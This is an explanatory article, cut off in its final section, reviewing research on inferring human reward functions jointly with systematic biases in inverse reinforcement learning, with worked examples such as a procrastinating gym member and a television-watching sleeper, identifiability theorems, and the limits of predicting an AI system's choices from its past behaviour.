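# Learning human biases and reward functions together: what the experiments show

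## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and why human error matters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns each situation or action a number for how desirable it is, and a computer searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of teaching a robot to scramble an egg. IRL, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, estimates the function from demonstrations instead. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips.

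Any such estimate needs an assumption about how people choose actions based on what they want. The usual assumption is that they choose well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that assumes she plans well could conclude that she likes losing sleep over deadlines that she misses, when in fact she underestimated the work, as people usually do. Researchers have therefore tried to infer people's errors along with what they want.

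### States, policies and planners

Nearly all of this work uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. At each step the person is in some state s and picks an action a. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the action leads to the next state s′, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the number the person attaches to doing a in s. For a driver, the state might be the car's position and speed, and the actions the movements of the wheel and pedals. A policy, π(a | s), describes what the person does in each state, or how likely each action is.

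Between the reward function and the policy stands the planner, the process that turns the one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as

p(R) = π

where p is the planner. It contains all of a person's rationality, limits and biases, a bias being a systematic departure from optimal planning as opposed to a random one. Other authors speak of a behavioural model and mean the same thing. IRL runs the equation backwards: the researcher observes π, assumes some p, and solves for R. A researcher who does not trust the assumed p has one equation and two unknowns, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone never fixes both.

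An optimal planner picks the action with the highest value Q in each state, where

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

In the Bellman equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards, averaged over the states that might come next. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

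Nobody acts optimally every time, so most IRL work assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions. The rationality coefficient β sets how noisy the choices are. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the choices approach optimality. When choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a person with weak preferences who chooses carefully from one with strong preferences who chooses carelessly.

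Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, people make no mistakes. Their choices look random to the researcher because each action carries some extra reward that only the person choosing can see.

With a planner in hand, the inference itself is an application of Bayes' rule. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, give it in this form:

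P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × π(a₁ | s₁, R) × π(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The program starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability that a person with that reward, planning in the assumed way, would have taken each observed action. Everything it infers about the reward therefore depends on the assumption about how people plan. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a very mild mistake in this assumption can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

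Steinhardt and Evans ran the calculation on an invented procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. By the sixth day, a program that assumed optimal planning plus random noise had concluded with high confidence that Alice did not care about the task. When she finished it, the program attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned roughly to its initial estimate. A second program, which allowed for the possibility that Alice overweights the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

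### Four systematic errors

Alice's trouble is with time. A standard planner discounts exponentially, giving a reward that arrives after t steps the weight γ^t. Under hyperbolic discounting the weight is

d(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where k sets the strength of the discounting. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, and the shape makes people change their minds. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use a choice between $100 on one day and $110 on the next. With k = 1, and time in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. Seen from 30 days ahead, the two sums are worth $3.23 and $3.44, so she would rather wait for the larger one. When the thirtieth day comes, she switches. An exponential discounter never does this, because a day's delay multiplies value by γ whenever the day falls. Exponential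 discounting is in fact the only kind that rules out such reversals, as Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out.

A person whose preferences are going to change may or may not see it coming. A naive agent plans as though her future self will share her present preferences. A sophisticated agent predicts her own later choices correctly and plans around them. Evans and colleagues cover both with one formula for the expected utility, EU, of taking action a in state s at a delay of d steps:

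EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The two agents differ in how they predict a′, their own next action. The naive agent sets the delay to d + 1, which assumes it will weigh rewards then as it does now. The sophisticated agent sets the delay to 0, because that is the delay it will apply when it chooses a′. In earlier economic work, Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999) found in *Doing It Now or Later* that naive people put off activities with immediate costs and rush into activities with immediate rewards. Sophistication reduces the procrastination but makes the rushing worse.

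Myopia is a simpler failure. The planner has a horizon of h steps, counts rewards in full up to the horizon, and ignores everything after it:

d(t) = 1 if t < h, and 0 otherwise

With a planning horizon of h = 1, the person looks only at the immediate reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) builds a catalogue of biases by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. It also includes a milder version of this bias, in which a low discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less instead of ignoring them.

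Risk sensitivity concerns outcomes that may or may not happen. An optimal planner averages the rewards of the possible outcomes. A risk-sensitive planner first passes each reward r through a curved function f and averages the results. One function that Chan and colleagues use, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is

f(r) = log(1 + r) for gains, and f(r) = −c log(1 + |r|) for losses

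where c sets how heavily losses weigh. Take a coin toss that wins 100 or loses 50. The average reward is +25. With c = 1 the average of f is about +0.3 and the person accepts the bet; with c = 2 it is about −1.6 and she refuses. Chan and colleagues note that planning with f is equivalent to planning optimally for the reward f(R) in place of R. So the same refusals fit a person who misjudges gambles and a person who simply minds losing that much, and somebody has to decide which of these to call an error.

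A person with a false belief may plan perfectly well, but for a world that does not exist. Her planner uses a wrong transition function, T̂, where the true one should be:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) calls T̂ the internal dynamics model and adds Boltzmann-style noise to the choices. Its examples include hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road, which happen because people tend to underestimate inertia. An IRL program that assumes the player knows the real dynamics learns the wrong reward. Optimism can also be represented as an error in T̂. Chan and colleagues multiply the true probability of each outcome by exp(ωv), where v is the outcome's value to the person, so a positive ω inflates the odds of good outcomes and a negative ω the odds of bad ones. People can also be wrong about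 the present state of the world. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes she knew it was closed might infer that she wanted the walk.

### The gym member who stays at home

Skalse and Abate give a small example that combines several of these ideas. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit that follows has a reward of 30. Going home at any point has a reward of 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights on successive steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

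| Step | Reward | Value seen before joining | Value seen after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | −1 | −1 | already paid |
| Exercise | −16 | −8 | −16 |
| Enjoy the benefit | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | | +1 | −1 |

Before joining, the whole plan is worth +1, which is more than going home is worth. After joining, the effort of exercising is immediate but the benefit is still a step away, so exercising is worth −1 and going home is better. A naive agent pays to join but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, who sticks to her original plan, joins, and exercises. A myopic agent with no other discounting and a horizon of one or two steps counts only negative rewards, so she does not join. With a horizon of three steps, she joins and exercises.

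Real members do something similar. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Those on a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, paying over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. The economists found this hard to reconcile with standard preferences and beliefs.

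Suppose, though, that a researcher knows only that one member joined and then went home. Naive hyperbolic discounting could explain this, but so could a dislike of exercise or a false belief. If the effort of exercising has a reward of −40 for this member, which outweighs the benefit, and she likes belonging to a gym enough to make joining worth +1, then an optimal planner with no discounting would join and go home. Alternatively, she may have planned soundly for a quiet gym, where the effort would have a reward of −16, and then found that joining led to a crowded one, where it has a reward of −40.

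With Boltzmann noise at β = 1, the naive discounter with the original rewards joins with probability 0.73 and then goes home with probability 0.73, which gives the two actions together a probability of 0.53. The optimal planner who likes membership and hates exercise takes the same two actions with probability 0.73. The actions are therefore mild evidence for the dislike of exercise, even if the naive explanation is the true one. A program that assumes optimal planning without discounting would all but rule out the original rewards, because such a planner with those rewards would go home after joining less than once in a million times.

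Each explanation calls for a different kind of help. The naive member might welcome a way to commit herself in advance, and the mistaken one needs to be told when the gym is quiet. The member who dislikes exercise would prefer to be left alone.

### Checking an inferred reward

Several explanations can fit the same actions, so researchers need a way to tell whether they have found the right one. They have checked inferred rewards against a reward they already knew, behaviour the program had not seen, and the opinions of human judges.

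With real people, the true reward is rarely available. Chan and colleagues point out that a researcher who collects people's "true" rewards from their reports or conduct has to assume something about how people report and behave, and if that assumption is wrong, the collected rewards are wrong too. They therefore use simulations, in which the researcher writes a reward function, builds a planner with a chosen bias, generates behaviour from the two, and tests whether the program can recover the reward. Chan and colleagues score the result by how much probability the program ends up giving to the true reward. Shah and colleagues have a computer plan optimally for the inferred reward and record what share of the maximum true reward it collects. The shortfall is the regret, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the expected return of the best possible policy minus that of the policy in use,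 both measured by the true reward.

A simulation tests only the errors that somebody thought to program. Researchers can study real people instead if they set the goal, as Reddy and colleagues did when 12 volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft down between two flags. This works only to the extent that the players adopt that goal. When people are time-inconsistent, even a fully known reward does not determine how much they lose. The gym member who stays at home loses 14 points of undiscounted reward, or 2 points by the weights she held before joining, but she gains 1 point by the weights she holds afterwards.

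Prediction can be tested without knowing a person's true reward function, which makes it the natural standard for real-life data. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, fitting their models to some episodes and testing them on others. Their best reward-learning model predicted the person's actual move 65% of the time on the road and 72% on the highway. Behavioural cloning, which copies actions and contains no reward function, achieved 69% and 79%. Skalse and Abate note that whether the learnt reward is really the person's own is essential to a researcher who wants to know people's preferences, but need not concern one who only wants to imitate them.

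Human judges can help test an inferred reward when the true reward is unknown. Evans and colleagues showed people the same short sequences of restaurant choices that they gave to their program, then compared people's explanations with the program's. They reasoned that people are experts at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations. This is plausible for choosing a restaurant but less so for complicated decisions, and judges may share the blind spots of the person they are judging. Evans and colleagues listed finding an alternative standard among their priorities for further work.

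### Why good prediction does not imply the right reward

Predicting an agent's moves tests only the policy p(R), so predictions can be accurate even when the planner and the reward are both wrong, if their errors cancel. Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small grid worlds, most of them biased, and trained a neural network to stand in for the agent's planner. One version learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, with nothing to push the planner towards sensible behaviour. For all twelve agents, it predicted moves in new grids better than any other version, getting 62% to 73% of them right, but planning with the rewards it inferred collected only 2.6% of the reward available. Another version replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm. For an agent that really was optimal, this version predicted only 26% of the moves, yet planning with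 its inferred rewards collected 98% of the reward available. Ties between equally good moves lower accuracy in these grids, but not by enough to explain why the version that predicted moves so much worse inferred much better rewards.

Long-term goals make the problem worse. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a man who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which he enjoys boring tasks predicts his behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but small errors about how the work serves it can easily predict less accurately. If it does, a program that selects the more accurate model will choose the wrong account of what he wants.

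More detailed observation might reveal that someone is doing a boring task to reach a goal, since they would do it in a particular, purposeful way. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but are wary of relying on it. They point out that linguists expected language models built on grammatical structure to work better, but models that treated a sentence as a plain string of words were better at predicting the next word.

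New circumstances expose some of these mistakes. If a short cut to the goal appears, the man takes it, while the model that assumes he enjoys the work predicts that he will keep doing it. But Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in many situations. People who know something about addiction still doubt it, because they know things that can't be learned from a record of his smoking.

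## What proofs say about separating bias from reward

More data about behaviour would not resolve cases like that of Bob the smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not narrow down the reward function at all, even when the researcher already knows how the world works and what the person would do in every situation.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

One theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function, including −R, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Behaviour does little to narrow down the planner either, since any planner that could produce π from some reward remains possible. The proof assumes that the person always does the same thing in the same state, but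 a state can include the person's whole history, so habits and memories are covered.

A small example shows how different the surviving explanations can be. Every evening Nora is either rested or tired, and she either watches television late or goes to sleep early. A late night always leaves her tired the next day, and an early night always leaves her rested. She watches when she is rested and sleeps when she is tired. One explanation is that Nora much prefers to be rested but thinks a late night leaves her tired only one time in ten. A planner that has this false belief but is otherwise optimal behaves exactly as Nora does, given the rewards in the first row of the table and a discount factor of 0.9. The four pairs of planner and rewards in the rows below produce the same behavior.

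| Planner | Rested, watch | Rested, sleep | Tired, watch | Tired, sleep | Best policy for this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans well but underestimates late nights | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | Sleep every night |
| Ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Carry on as now |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Sleep when rested, watch when tired |
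| Does what the top planner would do for the opposite reward | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Watch every night |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. Anyone can build them from a policy without knowing anything else about the person. The indifferent planner outputs the policy whatever the reward is. The greedy planner maximises only the immediate reward, so it outputs the policy when given a reward R_π that assigns 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy planner minimises the immediate reward, so it produces the same behaviour from −R_π.

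The bottom row applies the same reversal to the friend's explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). When the negated planner is given the negated reward, the two minus signs cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). In this account, Nora hates being rested and plans to get what she does not want, but she plans rather badly.

The choice of explanation matters to anyone trying to help Nora. If the friend is right, sleeping every night, starting from a rested evening, earns a total discounted reward of 5.0. Nora's own habit earns 1.3, and watching every night earns −4.7, the lowest value any policy can have. A helper who believed the explanation in the bottom row would therefore do Nora as much harm as possible.

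Playing safe does not solve the problem. Whatever policy π a helper follows, there is some reward function for which

regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward

The reason is that if R is possible, so is −R, and the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Any single policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the difference in value between the best and worst policies. In Nora's case that difference is 9.7, so a helper who cannot choose between the top and bottom rows risks a regret of at least 4.85 under one of them. This is a worst case, and a helper with some idea of which rewards are likely can do better on average.

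Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound for agents that see a distorted version of their reward, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In one of the reviews that NIPS (2018) published of Armstrong and Mindermann's accepted paper, the reviewer argued that extending the bound to human preferences took little work. The reviewer thought the important contribution was the argument about simplicity.

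### Whether simplicity can choose the right explanation

A planner that ignores its reward seems like a contrived explanation of behavior, and researchers usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length.

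The argument starts from the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. A program that contains this pair can apply p to R to get the policy π. With a little more code, it can combine a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero, or turn π into the reward R_π and combine that with the greedy planner, which only searches for the largest number in a list. If a programming language can express these steps in c bits or fewer, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. Flipping the signs of a planner and its reward is just as easy, so a pair whose reward is the exact opposite of what someone wants is nearly as simple as the true pair.

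Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the sensible explanation. They support this with informal arguments, but none of the results above show it. A sensible account of a person has to contain exact quantities for every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each effect.

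The explanation would also have to include judgements that the policy does not determine. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, people disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Specifying one set of judgements takes extra information, which makes the explanation longer. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one, though they accept that this is not proof.

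The argument has gaps. It depends on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the constant c to be low enough to seem reasonable, but they do not give a number. The number matters because a difference of 20 bits, though tiny next to a full description of a human being, makes the shorter explanation about a million times more probable under the prior. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so no later observation would change those odds. The NIPS reviewer made a related complaint about the submitted draft, saying that the constant could be large and that the central assumption lacked a justification. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

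The shortest program for Nora's policy might store her real planner and reward and apply the planner to the reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair and could hardly be much shorter than it, which would help the sensible explanation. But the shortest program might equally well simulate her brain, without any part that corresponds to a reward. Nobody has shown which is the case for people.

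The negated pair is harder to dismiss because it is the sensible pair with the signs flipped, so it contains the same information. The minus signs add only a few bits, and which version needs them depends on the language. Economists write utilities and maximise them, while control engineers write costs and minimise them. In a language designed for minimising, the planner that seeks the lowest number is the shorter one.

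Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann considered measures that count running time as well as length, and found that versions of the degenerate pairs still count as simple. Limiting only the reward's complexity does not rule out the pair with a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity does not rule out the greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in others.

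### Restricting the planner and varying the circumstances

The theorem allows the planner to be any function whatever. Researchers who fix the planner in advance get much further. Suppose they know that a person is Boltzmann-rational with exponential discounting, and also know the discount factor. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, the person's behaviour then fixes the reward up to a change of the form

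R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

where Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The change raises the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it makes no difference to the person's choices, and more data from the same environment cannot detect it. It does not alter the optimal policy either, as long as the environment stays the same.

The last term depends on the transition function T, so a change that can't be detected in one environment can usually be detected in another. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that observing the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to a constant.

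This works because the planner is known. When the planner is unknown, a second environment rules out some explanations but not others. Suppose a sleep tracker convinces Nora that late nights always make her tired, and she starts going to bed early every night. The greedy explanation, in which she gets a reward of 1 for watching television when rested, predicted that she would keep watching. But her new behavior rules out that explanation only if the reward has to stay the same. A researcher who counts the tracker as part of the state can write a new R_π that gives 1 for sleeping when there is a tracker. To rule out this new reward, the researcher has to assume that Nora does not care about the tracker for its own sake.

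The negated pair needs no such rewriting. The equation (−p)(−R) = p(R) holds before and after Nora gets the tracker, and in any other environment, so the two explanations always make the same predictions. Researchers can exclude the negated pair only by allowing a planner p without allowing −p. Boltzmann rationality does this when they require the rationality coefficient β to be positive, which means assuming that people tend to choose what they want. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, but it does not come from the data.

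An assumption about the planner can also be too weak to help much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning how to act and assumes only that her average regret approaches zero over time. Her behaviour then reveals her favourite action in each state but, in general, nothing else about her preferences. It need not show how she ranks the other actions, because the assumption allows her to make large mistakes as often as small ones. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead puts a limit on the error in the inferred reward, and that limit depends on how often she visits each state. But the paper points out that perfectly Boltzmann-rational behaviour requires perfect estimates of how good each action is, which is a lot to expect of a human.

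Experiments can sometimes separate explanations that passive observation cannot. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) models a user who updates her beliefs correctly and then distorts them through a bias. If the distortion is fixed, a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another, however long anyone watches. If the distortion depends on what the user already believes, as in confirmation bias, the experimenter can tell the two apart by setting the user's rewards to zero for a period. The experimenter therefore still has to know what kind of bias to look for.

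### Hyperbolic discounting hides the right policy

Hyperbolic discounting causes problems for inferring the reward even when the planner is known exactly. In their 2025 paper, Skalse and Abate assume the observer knows the person's discount function, noise level, environment and complete policy, but not her reward. They consider tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights fall so slowly that their sum is infinite, and an endless task could therefore have infinite value.

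They build Boltzmann-rational versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. Because the resolute agent keeps her original weights, her choice in a given state can depend on when she gets there. Suppose she can take a reward of 2 immediately or 3 one step later, and k = 1. If she faces the choice at the start, the larger reward is worth only 1.5, so she takes the 2. If she reaches it after two steps, the original weights make the options worth 0.67 and 0.75, so she waits for the 3.

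Ties are a problem for the sophisticated agent because she looks ahead to her future choices. For example, she might face a choice tomorrow between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 one step later. Tomorrow, both will be worth 1 to her, so she will be indifferent. But today they are worth 0.5 and 0.67, so she cares which one her future self picks. Skalse and Abate resolve this by assuming that she chooses at random between equally good actions.

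For the naive and sophisticated agents, they proved that behaviour determines the reward up to changes that shift the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. With exponential discounting, these changes do not affect the optimal policy. With any other discounting, they may. For example, a naive person with k = 1 and β = 1 chooses between an immediate outcome and one that arrives three steps later, which she weights by 1/4.

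| Reward function | Immediate option | Delayed option | Values to her | Values with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 2 | 12 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 8.7 |
| Costs | −8 | −28 | −8 and −7 | −8 and −20.4 |

Under both reward functions, the delayed option seems better to her by 1, so she picks it 73% of the time. But in the first case she is waiting for a larger gain, which an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would also do. In the second, she is putting off a bill of 8 until it has grown to 28. An observer who sees only her choices cannot tell whether to encourage the delay or prevent it.

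The general construction adds x to the immediate reward and x/d(t) to the reward that arrives after t steps. Her own discounting turns x/d(t) back into x, so the two additions cancel when she compares the rewards. Under any other discounting they don't cancel, and a large enough x, positive or negative, reverses the optimal choice. In the table, x is −10.

Skalse and Abate extend this to almost any environment that ends within a fixed number of steps. Their proof requires only that the person's actions affect the probability of entering some state, and that her discount over a single step differs from the one used to judge her. They add a reward for entering that state and subtract a larger one on the following step.

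The proofs concern behaviour in one environment. In the example, observing behaviour in more environments can help because the planner is known. If the delay were one step instead of three, the person would pick the later option 98% of the time if the options were gains and less than 1% of the time if they were costs. The proofs also show only that a misleading reward function exists. A researcher may have good reason to think it unlikely, for example because she knows which of the two options is a bill.

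Skalse and Abate's conclusion also assumes that a correct policy discounts exponentially. Someone who saw a strong preference for the present as part of what the person wants would judge the unpaid bill differently.

### When the reward is known but the beliefs are not

Unknown beliefs cause a similar problem even if the reward is known and the agent makes no mistakes in pursuing it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much observers who have watched an AI system in one environment can infer about its decisions in a new one. They assume that the system chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment.

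Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had naturally. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything in the original data. In one, when blood pressure is fixed, A succeeds 20% of the time and B 80%. In the other, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 40%. Nobody can tell from the system's past decisions which treatment it would choose for these patients.

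The data are still of some use. Without them, the success rate that the system expects from B could be anywhere from 100 percentage points below that of A to 100 points above it. With them, the range is from 40 points below to 80 points above. To find the limits, Bellot and colleagues imagine the worst and best possible outcomes for the patients whose blood pressure was not naturally at the new level. When the observers know nothing else about the patient, they can rule out a treatment d* only if some alternative d satisfies

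P(success and that level | d) > P(success and that level | d*) + P(not that level | d*)

In the example, the last term is 0.6 and the left side cannot exceed 0.4, so neither treatment can be ruled out. Ruling one out would require a blood pressure that more than half of the patients already had.

Bellot and colleagues also proved that watching the system in several environments narrows the range. If the system knows that something about the new environment has changed, but nobody knows how, its past behaviour rules nothing out. The same is true if the system's goal may be unrelated to the one observers measure. If the two goals are closely related, past behaviour still gives some information. Suppose that whenever the doctors' measure indicates success, there is at least a 90% chance that the system's own goal is met. Then the lower limit for B's advantage falls from −40 to −64 points. Learning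 about the system's beliefs this way therefore requires an assumption about its goal.

### Returning a set of rewards

If the data leave many rewards possible, a program could report all of them instead of choosing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several people who are all imperfect at the same task. For each person k the researcher declares a number ε_k, the most reward that this person could be losing compared with the best possible policy. The program keeps every reward function R for which

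best possible return under R − return of person k under R ≤ ε_k, for all k

The method doesn't require a model of how people err, because it assumes only a limit on the size of their losses. Each new person adds a condition, so the set of possible reward functions can only shrink.

Kim and colleagues proved that the remaining rewards agree closely with the truly optimal policy if some mixture of the demonstrators is near optimal and the declared losses are small. They also proved that the rewards can agree closely when nobody is near optimal, provided that the demonstrators are varied enough. This means that for every misleading reward, at least one demonstrator's behaviour would lose more under that reward than the researcher has declared possible. Two common alternatives can keep a substantial error in cases where this method's error becomes arbitrarily small. One assumes Boltzmann noise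 for each person, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators.

The results depend heavily on the declared losses, as Nora's case shows. Kim and colleagues rescale rewards so that they are never negative and add up to 1, and multiply returns by 1 − γ. On that scale, Nora loses 0.15 if the friend's explanation is right and 0.22 if she wants the opposite. A researcher who declares a maximum loss of 0.2 keeps the true reward and excludes the negated one. Declaring 0.25 keeps both, and declaring 0.1 excludes the true reward as well. The proofs assume that the true reward is never excluded, and the method cannot estimate ε_k from the behaviour.

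Even at 0.2, a weaker form of the negated reward passes the test. Halving the differences between its four numbers, and adding a constant so that they still sum to 1, leaves Nora's preferences between policies unchanged but lowers her loss to 0.11. As long as every declared loss is above zero, a sufficiently flattened version of any reward function will pass. Kim and colleagues recognise the extreme case, a constant reward that makes all behaviour equally good, and discuss ways to exclude such uninformative answers. But those ways are further assumptions, and the size of the set alone does not determine which of its members to act on.

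### Normative assumptions

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to humans too, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Examples from the work above are that β is positive, that Nora does not care about sleep trackers for their own sake, and that a demonstrator loses no more than ε. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

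Better predictions are not evidence for such assumptions, as they would be for ordinary scientific ones. The forum post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts them with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict its behavior. The post argues that people instead attribute preferences to find out what would satisfy someone, and that the preferences most useful for prediction may not be the right ones for that purpose.

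Looking inside the agent could supply some of the missing evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But anyone reading the code would have to be sure that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that, and the variables in a human brain don't have labels at all.

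Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the underlying difficulty in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Given unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considered it far from solved.

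His argument depends on what the inferred reward is for. A machine can do a task as well as an expert by copying the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert makes for a better copy. To do the task better than the expert, the machine has to identify which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard. That information comes entirely from the model of human error, so the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Aiming for accuracy doesn't help in building it, because a perfectly accurate model of the expert reproduces the mistakes too.

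Christiano doubted that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. He also warned against looking for whatever the brain is optimising, because that is most likely something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean when they ask what someone wants. Cognitive science might even show that this question has no well-defined answer.

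He was more optimistic about narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors can be approximately right. He did not expect such models to work for designing a city or running a company.

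## Inferring preferences with a fixed list of possible biases

Christiano thought a simple model of people's errors might be good enough for narrow tasks. For such tasks, researchers can list a few likely biases and use data to choose among them. Evans and colleagues did this in 2016 for people choosing where to eat. Their program jointly infers a person's reward function, beliefs, and the kind and strength of their bias, but it considers only the biases on its list.

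### Five unknowns

Evans and colleagues describe a person by five unknowns:

θ = (R, b, Y, k, β)

R contains the reward of each restaurant, and b is the person's belief about things she may not know, such as whether a restaurant is open. Y is her type, which can be a non-discounter, a naive hyperbolic discounter or a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter. k is the strength of her discounting, and β is the rationality coefficient. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as she walks, so if she finds a restaurant closed, she makes a new plan.

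Each θ specifies a complete planner and a complete reward function. A computer can therefore simulate that person and calculate how likely she is to take each step. Bayes' rule then applies to the whole of θ instead of to the reward alone:

P(θ | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁, …, aₙ | θ)

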